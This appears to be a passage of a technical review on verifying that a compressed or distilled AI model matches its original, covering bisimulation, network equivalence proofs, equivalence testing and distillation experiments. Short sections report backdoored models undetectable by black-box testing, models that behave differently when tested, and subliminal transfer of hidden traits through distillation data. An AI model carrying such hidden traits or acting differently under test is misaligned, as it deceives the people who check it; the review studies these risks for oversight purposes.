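Angius and Primiero show that approximate copying isn't transitive either, so an approximate copy of an approximate copy may not be an approximate copy of the original. For example, an oven that defrosts and grills shares one function with an oven that heats and defrosts, and another with an oven that grills and toasts, but those last two ovens have no function in common. The distributional equivalence of Axtell and colleagues has the same weakness, since two differences too small to detect can add up to one that is easy to detect.

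The hospital can prevent this drift by comparing every release with the original reference, not just with the previous release. Every approved release then stays within 2 points of the original. To make these comparisons, the hospital has to keep the large model available, or at least its answers to a fixed set of questions. Medical regulators face a similar problem when companies justify a new device by comparing it with one that was itself approved by comparison.

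### When two systems satisfy all the same formulas

Two systems can allow the same sequences of actions and still behave differently, so comparing lists of those sequences can't prove that a copy is exact. For example, suppose two booking systems ask for a patient's name and then book a doctor or a nurse. The first lets the patient choose after giving a name. The second picks at random while the patient is typing and then offers only that option. Their logs would contain the same two sequences, name then doctor and name then nurse. But a patient who wants a doctor can always get one from the first system and only sometimes from the second.

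Bisimulation, which Istrate proposed for comparing social simulations, captures this difference. Two systems are bisimilar if someone can pair up their states in a way that meets three conditions:

- Each starting state of one system is paired with a starting state of the other.
- Paired states have the same labels, such as "door open".
- Whenever either system can take a step from a paired state, the other can take a matching step, and the two resulting states are also paired.

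The booking systems fail the last condition because, once the patient has given a name, one system offers both a doctor and a nurse, while the other has no state that offers both.

The computer scientists Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner connected bisimulation to a simple modal logic, a language for describing what a system could do next. Its formulas can express claims such as "after every name entry, the patient can choose a doctor", which is true of only one of the booking systems. The Hennessy–Milner theorem states that bisimilar systems satisfy exactly the same formulas. If each state has only finitely many possible next states, systems that satisfy exactly the same formulas are also bisimilar. Angius and Primiero use a related theorem for a richer logic, which includes "always" and "eventually" and can therefore express the microwave rule.

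The hospital would like this guarantee. If its two models were bisimilar, any property stated in the logic that held for one would hold for the other, including properties no reviewer had thought to check. But the logic can only refer to the labels. To state that a model never gives dangerous advice, someone first has to label the states in which its advice is dangerous, and that is most of the work of a safety review.

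The other obstacle is that a language model has far too many states. Programs can check bisimulation efficiently relative to the number of states, but a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments allows 10^500 possible texts that are just 100 words or fragments long.

Bisimulation also has a version for systems that behave randomly. *Formal Foundations for Controlled Stochastic Activity Networks* (2025) requires equivalent states to have the same probability of moving into each group of equivalent states, and proves that this relation is transitive. The probabilities must match exactly, so the relation is most useful when engineers build the copy to satisfy it. *AI in a vat* (2025) applies bisimulation to the simulated worlds in which people test AI agents. Merging bisimilar states makes such a world smaller without changing the probability of any observation the agent might make.

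### Proving that two neural networks agree

Researchers who compare neural networks usually try to prove a weaker property than bisimulation. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) reviews two definitions that apply to a chosen region of inputs, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given photograph. Within that region, two networks are top-1 equivalent if they always rank the same answer first, and ε-equivalent if their outputs always differ by less than ε.

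Neither top-1 equivalence nor ε-equivalence implies the other. If one network gives "refer" a probability of 51% and another gives it 49%, their outputs are close but their top answers may differ. If they give it 51% and 99%, they agree on the top answer, but only the first would set off the hospital's low-confidence alarm. If network A is top-1 equivalent to B, and B to C, on the same region, then A is top-1 equivalent to C. With ε-equivalence the margins add up, so if A is within ε of B and B is within ε of C, A is only guaranteed to be within 2ε of C.

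A test checks one input, but a proof has to cover every input in the region. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that programs called verifiers search for a counterexample. If a verifier can show that none exists, it has proved the property. To prove that two networks are equivalent, it searches for an input on which their outputs disagree.

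One approach turns both networks into a single optimisation problem. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The solver needs a yes-or-no variable for each neuron to record which case applies, so each added neuron can double the number of combinations. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* mentions two small networks for reading handwritten digits that have 84 ReLU neurons between them. That allows up to 2^84 combinations, or about 20 million billion billion, though a good solver can rule out many of them at once.

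A faster approach calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the difference between the networks. Suppose two identical networks return their input, a number between 0 and 1. A verifier that bounds each output separately can conclude only that the difference lies between −1 and 1. If the verifier tracks the difference instead, it gets exactly zero, because both networks start with the same input and apply the same operations to it. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through a similar example with two copies of a small network.

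These ranges usually include outputs that the networks can't produce, so the verifier is in effect checking an inexact copy of the real networks. Any guarantee it proves also holds for the real networks, but a violation it finds may be a false alarm.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to deal with false alarms. The verifier runs the suspicious inputs through the real network. If the violation isn't real, the verifier splits the problem in two, for instance into the cases where a neuron's input is positive and where it is negative, so that it can calculate narrower ranges for each part. It continues until it has proved every part or found a real counterexample. Fukuda and colleagues instead split on the difference between two corresponding neurons, and solved more of their 817 test problems than the other methods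 they tested. They compared one network's outputs on two similar inputs, rather than two networks' outputs on the same input, but both tasks involve tracking differences between paired neurons.

These methods are well suited to checking compressed models. *CEG4N* (2022) checks whether a network stored at lower precision still gives the same top answers as the original, and uses any counterexample to adjust the compression. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) points out that removing some of a network's weights invariably changes its behaviour, so top-1 equivalence over a large region is usually false. Earlier proofs covered only small neighbourhoods around particular data points.

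*Revisiting Differential Verification* proposes the weaker goal that the candidate give the same top answer as the reference wherever the reference's confidence is above a chosen threshold. In the hospital's case, this would cover the questions that the large model answers with high confidence, but not the ones where its confidence is low and a referral probably matters most. The guarantee also doesn't carry over to a copy of a copy, because a student may have low confidence in an answer that its teacher gave with high confidence, and a model checked only against the student could then answer differently.

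The networks in this research are much smaller than language models. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives 64 to 512 neurons as the upper limit for tools that check a network's program code. Fukuda and colleagues' test problems include 300-neuron networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Specialised verifiers can handle larger networks by working with an idealised mathematical description, but none of these methods comes close to proving that the hospital's student, with its billions of weights, agrees with its teacher. It is also unclear what region of inputs such a proof should cover. A small change to an image usually doesn't change its meaning, but adding "not" to a doctor's question can reverse the right answer.

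Researchers can check whether two programs run the same large model's weights in the same way. Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, compare versions of models written for two widely used software packages, Transformers and vLLM. Their tool, Emerge, first matches the inputs and weights, even when one package stores a table of weights with its rows and columns swapped. If two operations are the same and have the same inputs, their outputs must match. Where the packages use different operations that produce the same numbers, Emerge proposes a general rule for treating them as equivalent and tests the rule before relying on it. It continues until it has matched the final outputs or can't find any more matches.

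Emerge found 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new problems that developers confirmed. It can handle large models because it only has to show that both programs use the weights in the same way, not work out what the weights do. This could help the hospital if it moved its large model to different software, but not if it replaced the model with the student, whose weights are different. The result isn't always a full proof, because Zhan and colleagues use a solver to check some rules but rely on random tests for operations whose inner workings the tool can't analyse.

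### What outside testing cannot rule out

Without a proof, the hospital has to judge the student by its answers. Angius and Primiero note that two systems may behave alike for as long as anyone watches them and still differ. More testing is more likely to reveal an accidental difference, but it may not reveal a deliberate one. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone can tamper with certain models so that no practical amount of black-box testing, which uses only inputs and outputs, can distinguish them from the clean versions.

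## Statistical tests of whether two models behave alike

Nobody can prove that the hospital's two models agree, so the hospital has to compare their answers to a sample of questions and infer how similar their answers to the rest would be. The result depends heavily on whether the hospital requires evidence that the models differ or evidence that they are alike.

### Why finding no difference proves little

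An ordinary significance test assumes that two models are equally good and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. A small sample, such as the ten runs Axtell and colleagues did of each of their culture models, rarely contradicts it.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, calculated the risk of releasing every update that hasn't been shown to be harmful. In their example, an update scores 20 percentage points worse than the current model, the developer tolerates a loss of 5 points, and the measurement has a standard error of 10 points. The developer will release this update 56% of the time if they release unless a test detects too large a loss, but less than 0.1% of the time if they require evidence that the loss is under 5 points.

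Checking more groups of cases can make the first rule worse. Testers who run many tests usually demand stronger evidence from each one to avoid false alarms, and that makes real harm harder to detect. In one simulation with 512 test cases per group, an update's loss exceeded the tolerance by a tenth in a single group. The first rule released the update in 92.7% of trials when that was the only group and in 99.7% when there were 32. A non-inferiority test released it in only 2.6% of trials with 32 groups. No test could easily have detected such a small excess, but a non-inferiority test blocks any update that hasn't been shown to be good enough, even if it detects no harm.

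The hospital can therefore require a pass in every group of patients, each at the usual 5% level, without correcting for multiple tests. A harmful student has to pass in the group it harms, and the chance of that is at most 5%. But good candidates fail too. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on real images of handwritten digits, it kept the old model every time because there was too little data.

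### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

Let D be the candidate's accuracy minus the reference's, and let m be the equivalence margin.

| | Equivalence | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption that the data must contradict | D ≤ −m or D ≥ m | D ≤ −m |
| Claim that a pass supports | −m < D < m | D > −m |
| Rule for passing | The whole 90% confidence interval for D lies between −m and m | The lower end of that interval lies above −m |

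The usual equivalence test is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. One test checks whether the data rule out that the candidate is worse by m or more, and the other whether they rule out that it is better by m or more. Each test has a 5% risk of error, which is why the interval is set at 90%, with 5% left out at each end. The risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, because D cannot be both below −m and above m.

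Suppose the hospital gives both models the same 1,000 past cases, and specialists have already settled which patients needed a referral.

| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model right | 837 | 63 | 900 |
| Large model wrong | 58 | 42 | 100 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

The large model is right 90.0% of the time and the student 89.5%, so D is −0.5 points. There are 63 + 58 = 121 flips, about 12% of cases. The other cases don't contribute to the difference because both models were right or both were wrong. The standard error therefore depends almost entirely on the flip rate, and is about √(0.121 / 1,000) = 0.011, or 1.1 points. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of −0.5, from about −2.3 to +1.3 points.

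The student passes both tests with a 3-point margin and fails both with a 2-point margin. The failure means only that 1,000 cases aren't enough to rule out the student being more than 2 points worse. If the hospital had given each model a different set of 1,000 cases, the interval would have been wider, from about −2.7 to +1.7.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for planning the sample size, where f is the flip rate and the two models are assumed to be equally accurate:

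n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × f / m²

With 12.1% flips and a 2-point margin, the formula gives about 1,900 cases. Halving the margin quadruples the number. The formula's sample size gives an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test, although Singh presents this as the chance of passing TOST. TOST is an equivalence test and can fail on either side, so 1,900 cases give only about a 60% chance of passing it, and an 80% chance takes about 2,600. If the student really is half a point worse, even the non-inferiority test needs about 3,300 cases for an 80% chance.

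The number of questions a comparison needs depends more on how often the models flip than on how hard the questions are. By Singh's figures, a comparison with a 2-point margin typically needs 749 questions on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. It needs 2,164 on MMLU, an easier test of general knowledge, because compressed models flip about three times as often on it.

### What flips reveal

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposed counting *flips*, the answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and this became a standard measure for compressed models. It argued that a compressed model should work as a drop-in replacement, so developers should measure its distance from the original as well as its ability. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) counts any change in the top answer as a flip, including a change from one wrong answer to another. The two definitions are the same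 when the only possible answers are to refer or not to refer.

In the hospital's example, the student gives wrong advice on 63 cases that the large model got right, although their totals differ by only five. Models can disagree even when their totals are equal. Singh found 145 published comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same score as its original, and in 128 of them some answers still flipped. In the most extreme comparison, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right.

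*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) starts from the fact that two models get the same score on any question they answer identically. Their accuracies therefore can't differ by more than the share of questions on which they disagree, and this holds even if nobody knows the right answers. If the hospital could establish that its models disagree on fewer than 1% of referrals, it would know that switching would lower accuracy by less than one percentage point. If they disagree more often, specialists need to judge only the disagreements, which in the example means 121 cases instead of 1,000. They would learn which model is better, but not how often both are wrong.

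Balachandran tested this on replayed data from 785 pairs of old and updated models. Of the harmless updates, 56% passed without any labelled cases. Where labels were needed, the median number was 327, compared with 2,906 when cases were labelled at random. The method works only when a score depends solely on the answer. It doesn't cover free-text advice, which is almost never identical word for word.

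An anytime-valid test lets testers look at the results as often as they like and stop once they have enough evidence. With an ordinary test, repeated looks raise the risk of a false pass. Trying many candidates on the same cases also raises that risk. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful to release, and at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. When they divided the allowed 5% risk of a false pass among the candidates, this fell to 3.0%.

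### Rare harms

Some harms are so rare that a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none. If a model fails once in 10,000 trials on average, its chance of completing 30,000 trials without failing is (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000, or about 5%. So if testers see no failures in 30,000 trials, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. In general, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

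*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) applies this rule to a model that made no errors in 100 trials, and concludes only that its error rate is probably under 3%. The common method of calculating confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the observed results would have put the rate at exactly zero, because resampling a list with no errors never produces an error.

A model has to be much safer than the limit to be likely to pass such a test. One that fails on average once in 20,000 trials has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

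Comparing two rare rates takes even more trials, because chance affects both counts. Suppose the large model gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers, and the hospital wants to show that the student doesn't do so twice as often. The margin is then 1 in 10,000. With a one-sided 5% test, an 80% chance of passing and equal true rates, the number of trials per model is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.0001 / 0.0001² ≈ 124,000.

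Each model would give dangerous advice only about 12 times in all those trials. If both models answer the same questions and half their failures coincide, about 62,000 questions are enough. For harms that occur once in a million answers, all these sample sizes are 100 times larger.

The hospital could save effort by testing on difficult questions. If both models fail on 1% of these, it takes only about 1,200 questions per model to show that the student's failure rate isn't double the other model's. But the student might do relatively worse on ordinary questions, and the hospital can't convert the result into a failure rate for daily use without knowing how often difficult questions come up.

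Each failure also has to be recognised, at this scale probably by another AI model. If that model misses half the dangerous answers, 30,000 trials without a recorded failure rule out only failure rates above 2 in 10,000.

### Who sets the margin, and on what grounds

Whoever is responsible for the consequences should set the margin, because a supplier has an incentive to choose a wide one. If the hospital sees 5,000 emergencies a year, a 2-percentage-point margin on the rate of missed emergencies means accepting up to 100 more missed emergencies a year.

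Drug regulators set standard margins for comparing a generic medicine with the original, but AI developers often set none. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none stated a margin in advance. Ten described the difference only in words such as "negligible".

Researchers who do choose margins have justified them in several ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points because the groups of models it compared were 30 to 48 points apart, and repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared models' accuracy on the same kinds of puzzle in English and Korean. It used a margin of 10 points because its benchmark defines easy, medium and hard puzzles by bands of accuracy that extend 10 points either side of a target. The differences ranged from −2.7 to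 +5.0 points, so every model it analysed passed.

Other margins are based on how much scores vary. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared a small model with a larger commercial one on a five-point rating scale and set the margin at 0.25, well under half a standard deviation. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229. This excludes zero but lies within the margin, so the models were detectably different but close enough to count as equivalent.

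None of these grounds concerns harm. They may suit research on puzzles or sound quality, but a difference that is small compared with the variation in scores can still lead to deaths, so the hospital has to work from the number of patients affected.

Whoever runs the test also has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick the margin that gives the conclusion they want. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tested ten pairs of models and found five equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on its measure of prediction error, and all ten with a margin of 0.03.

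Testing against a margin also requires enough data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested whether prompting models to reason longer changed their accuracy by less than 5 points, but ran each setting only three times, which gives a poor estimate of how much results vary by chance.

Ferrara avoided choosing a margin by reporting the tightest one that the data support. Ferrara altered the internal computations of language models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than guesses, and TOST limited any advantage over guessing to 0.15 percentage points on the study's measure. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) likewise lists the smallest tolerance it could certify for each model update. For the hospital's student, the tightest margin is about 2.3 points, so a hospital that can tolerate 3 points could accept the student on this evidence, but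 one that can tolerate only 1 could not. Reporting the tightest margin lets each hospital apply its own standard, though it must still choose that standard.

A very narrow margin of error can give a false sense of precision, because it accounts only for sampling error. In Ferrara's study, counting unreadable answers as non-detections instead of discarding them moved the result by far more than its margin of error. Singh found that changing the rule for extracting answers from the same text raised one model's measured accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%.

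### When the measure misses the difference

Two different systems can pass an equivalence test because the measure doesn't capture how they differ. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) took Korean translations of whole documents and made scrambled versions that combined passages from different translation systems, so the tone could change from one sentence to the next. Professional translators scored both kinds passage by passage, and the average scores were equivalent within 3 points out of 100. But when other readers saw matched excerpts side by side, they identified the one by a single translator 87.3% of the time.

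Kim and colleagues carefully justified their margin, which was about a fifth of a standard deviation and smaller than the usual disagreement between raters. But their scoring method could not effectively record inconsistency between passages. The hospital can guard against a similar flaw by including a third model that it has deliberately made worse, such as one that never recommends a specialist. If that model also passes, the test is useless for judging referrals.

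### Does a pass still hold in use?

Testers often need to know whether a particular pass will hold somewhere else, which an average can't tell them. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, ran the same smart-home commands in a simulator and in a real home, where a camera watched the lights. They defined two measures:

- Verdict fidelity is the probability that a scenario gets the same verdict, pass or fail, in both settings.
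- False clearance risk is the probability that a scenario fails in the real home, given that it passed in the simulator.

The second matters more for safety. When nearly every scenario fails in both settings, verdict fidelity is high even if the few passes are all wrong.

The simulator passed all 240 trials of switching a light. How many of those passes were false depended on what counted as success:

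| What had to be correct | False passes out of 240 |
|---|---|
| The state when the software reported the command complete | 240 |
| The state the software reported at a set moment afterwards | 20 |
| The light itself at that moment, as seen by the camera | 42 |
| The final state, once everything had settled | 0 |

The false clearance risk for the same actions was thus 100%, 8%, 18% or 0%. A light that responds a fraction of a second late does no harm, but the same delay could matter if an agent switches off a heater and immediately checks that it is off.

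The researchers then used failure rates from these and similar trials to predict which passes would fail in a new arrangement, where opening a door switches on a lamp. In all eleven sessions, their predictions beat those of a simpler method that did not account for what counted as success. But under steady lighting, a table of each device's past delays did better in seven of eight sessions. Agreement between two tests is weak evidence if both leave out the same feature of the real world. Results from a second simulator never conflicted with the first's where both were conclusive, but the second simulator missed the same kinds of failure.

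This is a first attempt at the top level of Oefinger and colleagues' ladder, where results in simulation predict results in reality. The evidence for prediction comes from 132 trials in one home. At two other sites, the checks the equipment allowed found no false passes, because the devices reported a change only after confirming it.

Both measures can also be used to compare a candidate with a reference. In the hospital's example, verdict fidelity, the share of cases without a flip, is 87.9%. The false clearance risk is 7%, because the student gets 63 of the large model's 900 successes wrong, which the half-point difference in accuracy does not reveal.

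### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Suppose that in one case the large model recommends a referral with 80% probability and the student with 60%. Their most likely answers agree, so there is no flip. But if both models sample their answers from these probabilities, the student will fail to refer the patient 40% of the time, twice as often as the large model.

*Sirius-Tiamat* measures such shifts by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. In this example, the distance is (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2. The models' probabilities for any answer, or set of answers, can differ by at most this distance. If the hospital could show that the distance was below 1 in 10,000 on some question, then the student's probability of giving any kind of dangerous advice there could exceed the large model's by at most that amount.

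*Accuracy is Not All You Need* uses a different measure, KL divergence. For each possible answer, it multiplies the reference's probability by the logarithm of the ratio of the reference's probability to the candidate's, then adds up the results. KL divergence is large when the candidate rarely gives an answer that the reference gives often. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains that the number of flips a given divergence causes depends on how many questions the reference nearly answered differently.

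Some differences appear even when the model hasn't changed, so *Sirius-Tiamat* reruns the original with the questions in different orders and batch sizes and counts the resulting flips. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues similarly compared their market model with itself.

Free-text answers are harder to compare because there are too many possible ones to list. Testers can collect 200 answers from each model to the same question, convert each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and measure how far apart the two sets are. They then mix all the answers, split them at random into two new sets, and measure the distance again, repeating this many times. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the random ones, the models probably differ. Researchers use such tests to detect unannounced changes in commercial AI services.

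Such a test is good at detecting differences, but a pass doesn't show that the models behave alike, because a test with 20 answers per model would miss a difference more often than one with 200. The student may also fail just because it writes shorter sentences. To claim equivalence, the hospital would need to set the largest distance it would accept, and it is hard to say how many patients a distance of 0.1 would affect.

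### When the reference is a panel of people

The trusted reference is sometimes a group of people. The hospital's specialists can't mark 124,000 answers, so the hospital might want an AI model to do some of the marking. Specialists disagree, so there may be no agreed right answer to score the model against.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses the disagreement among human markers as its standard. The test leaves out one marker at a time and compares how well that person and the model each agree with the rest of the panel. The model can replace human markers if it does about as well as the person left out in at least half of these comparisons. Because the model is cheaper than a person, the test allows it to do worse by up to a non-inferiority margin, which someone has to choose.

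The original test requires the same people to mark every item, which busy specialists rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human marks for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how well the marks agree with and without the replacement. The model passes if the replacement lowers agreement by no more than the allowed margin. About 100 items are often enough.

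Like any other reference, a panel can be wrong, and a model then scores better if it makes the same mistakes. A hundred items may also include only two or three dangerous answers, so a model could pass without showing that it can recognise them.

### What no sample can show

All these calculations assume that the test questions are a random sample of the questions the model will get in use. Zhang and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover groups nobody checked or later changes. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently on the ward.

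A kind of question that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the total has about a 90% chance of being missing from a sample of 1,000. A larger sample helps with rare questions, but not with those that nobody asks yet. Suppose the 1,000 past cases all involved adults, and the hospital then opens a children's ward that supplies a tenth of its questions. If the student is 40 points worse than the large model on children and still half a point worse on adults, it is now about 4.5 points worse overall, although it passed its test with a 3-point margin.

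## Experiments on what distillation preserves

The supplier trained the hospital's student to imitate the large model, but that doesn't guarantee the student will answer untested kinds of question as the large model would. Researchers have trained thousands of students and compared them with their teachers. Most students became good at the task but matched their teachers less closely than one would expect from training by imitation. Some also inherited habits that nobody meant to pass on.

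### Two ways to train a student

The simpler method uses sampled text. The supplier sends the teacher many questions, collects its answers and trains the student to make those answers likely. For a question x and the teacher's answer y, training minimises

−log p_S(y | x)

where p_S(y | x) is the probability that the student would write y. The supplier needs only the teacher's text, which any customer can buy.

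The other method uses output probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training minimises the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's:

Σ p_T(k) × log [p_T(k) / p_S(k)]

The sum runs over all tokens k, at every position in the text. Many developers also train on known correct answers and weight the teacher's part of the objective by a number α between 0 and 1.

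Suppose the teacher model would refer a patient with chest pain 80% of the time and not refer them 20% of the time. Training on its output probabilities gives the student both figures, but a single sampled answer contains only one of the two recommendations. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) describe training on sampled text as a substitute for matching the teacher's probabilities over all possible answers, which is impractical to compute. With enough samples, the two methods have the same target, but a limited sample may omit the teacher's rare answers.

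### Good students that disagree with their teachers

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distinguished fidelity from generalisation, which is how well a student handles new data. They distilled image classifiers into students of the same design, so the students had the capacity to copy their teachers exactly. On handwritten digits, with enough extra images, student and teacher agreed more than 99% of the time. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed well below that. Adding computer-generated images brought the student closer to its teacher but made it less accurate. The student had been outperforming its teacher, which was possible only because the two sometimes disagreed.

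When the teacher was a group of three networks, and so better than any single student, students that agreed with it more closely were slightly more accurate. But a large gap in agreement remained, and using bigger students barely narrowed it. Stanton and colleagues concluded that a main cause was the training itself, which fails to find a solution that matches the teacher even when one exists.

Stanton and colleagues also pointed out that agreement can be misleading. Two models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of questions, even if their training was unrelated. They therefore trained another student from an unrelated teacher and checked whether the original student agreed with the original teacher more than the new student did. The hospital could make the same comparison using an unrelated medical model with a similar exam score.

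Later results vary with the kind of model. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* found that on small datasets, students that matched their teachers more closely also gained more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between a student language model's performance and its agreement with its teacher. A good exam score is therefore poor evidence that the hospital's student works like the large model.

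### How much comes from the teacher

A student model can improve even when its teacher's outputs contain no information about the right answer. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained 4,189 small models on images, audio and text. They compared distilled students with models trained without a teacher, and with models whose "teacher" gave every answer the same probability. The table gives the best accuracy in each condition for one teacher per task.

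| Task | No teacher | Uninformative teacher | Real teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken commands | 87.0% | 89.2% | 88.7% |
| Classifying photographs (TinyImageNet) | 64.0% | 65.7% | 64.4% |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | 68.0% | 68.4% | 70.3% |
| Predicting the next letter of Shakespeare | 57.4% | 57.8% | 58.3% |

An uninformative teacher helps students because it discourages overconfidence. In the top two rows, it helped more than the real teacher, so the students' gains there are not evidence that they inherited anything. The real teacher helped more in the other two rows.

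To see what distillation added, Mason-Williams and colleagues separated the teacher's correct predictions from its wrong ones. On Shakespeare, students agreed with the teacher's wrong predictions up to 10 percentage points more often than the best control did, but with its correct ones only about 2 points more often. Some of this imbalance is expected, because models trained without the teacher already find most of the right answers, which leaves less room for agreement on those to rise. But the imbalance also means that much of what a student gets from its teacher, beyond what it would have learned from the data, is the teacher's mistakes.

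The training objective helps explain this. For a wrong answer k, the objective's slope with respect to the student's score for k is p_S(k) − α × p_T(k), so training pushes the student towards p_S(k) = α × p_T(k). Suppose the large model gives 70% probability to an adult dose for a small child, and the training data contain the correct dose. Training then pushes the student towards giving the wrong dose a probability of 63% if α is 0.9, or 7% if α is 0.1.

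To test this, the researchers trained a teacher on a copy of Shakespeare in which "tha" replaced every "the", then counted how often models completed "th" as "tha" or "the" in ordinary text. A model trained without this teacher wrote "tha" about 106 times and "the" 665 times. Students with α at 0.9 wrote "tha" 436 times and "the" 344 times, close to the teacher's counts. Students with α at 0.1 were no more likely to write "tha" than the model trained without the teacher.

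Larger students copied more of both the teacher's correct answers and its errors, especially the errors. Developers can weaken the copying by raising the temperature, a setting that evens out the teacher's probabilities before the student learns from them. With a smaller student on Shakespeare, raising it from 1 to 4 cut the extra agreement on errors from 6.3 to 2.2 points, but also cut it on correct answers from 1.9 to 0.1. These models are tiny by current standards, so the figures may not apply to the hospital's student.

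### What happens to a teacher's uncertainty

Cui and Pei distilled GPT-2, a language model from 2019, into the smaller DistilGPT2 using biomedical questions. When students were trained on one sampled answer per question, their own answers varied less than the teacher's, presumably because one sample shows only one of the answers the teacher might have given. But in another experiment, 20 students started from the same weights and trained on the same teacher answers, and their answers varied slightly more than the teacher's. The hospital therefore can't predict whether its low-confidence alarm will go off too often or too rarely with the student.

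Using five teacher answers per question instead of one raised the similarity between the students' answers and the reference answers from 0.319 to 0.353, or to 0.365 with the best methods. It also roughly doubled the students' scores for reproducing the teacher's pattern of variation, but they still scored no higher than a model fine-tuned without distillation.

Cui and Pei also found that small changes to students' starting weights made the students less like their teacher and less like one another. If the supplier trains a second student from the same teacher, the hospital can't rely on its tests of the first to judge the second.

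### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait of its teacher from data that seem to have nothing to do with the trait. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers instruct a model to love an animal, such as owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any output that refers to the animal.
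3. They train a copy of the original model on the remaining lists.
4. They ask this student about its favourite animal.

In a version with Qwen2.5-7B, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that the student of a cat-loving teacher chose cats in 91.1% of its answers. The original model chose them in 3.1%, and a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher chose them in 2.9%. This control shows that the preference came from the teacher and not from training on numbers.

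The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model, and Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose training moves the teacher's weights a small step Δ away from the shared starting point. Its outputs then change by about JΔ, where J records how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own step is

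Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. It generally moves at least slightly towards the teacher's weights, and therefore towards the teacher's behaviour on other subjects too. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights than the teacher, because its outputs then respond differently to weight changes. The argument also covers only one small step, while real training takes thousands.

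Researchers have proposed several explanations for how numbers can carry a preference. One is that making certain numbers more likely also makes certain animal names more likely. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference still transferred when other researchers excluded the linked numbers. Those researchers traced the signal to the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens.

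Blank and colleagues attribute the effect to a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that pushes its behaviour towards a trait. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the vector to a model that had no instruction about animals, students trained on its numbers acquired the preference. They tried 16 animals, and preferences for the four whose vectors failed to shift the original model's preferences, such as frogs and giraffes, didn't transfer. In their experiments, the trait transferred only with low-rank training, which adjusts a small set of added weights, so their explanation may not cover every kind of distillation.

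The effect has limits. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the usual set-up worked in only one of four models, and failed for a more complex bias, the claim that AI is superior to humans. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a case of transfer between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects. The hospital should ask whether its student started from the same model as its teacher, and it shouldn't accept a clean-looking training set as proof that no trait transferred.

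### Benchmark knowledge and a hidden trigger

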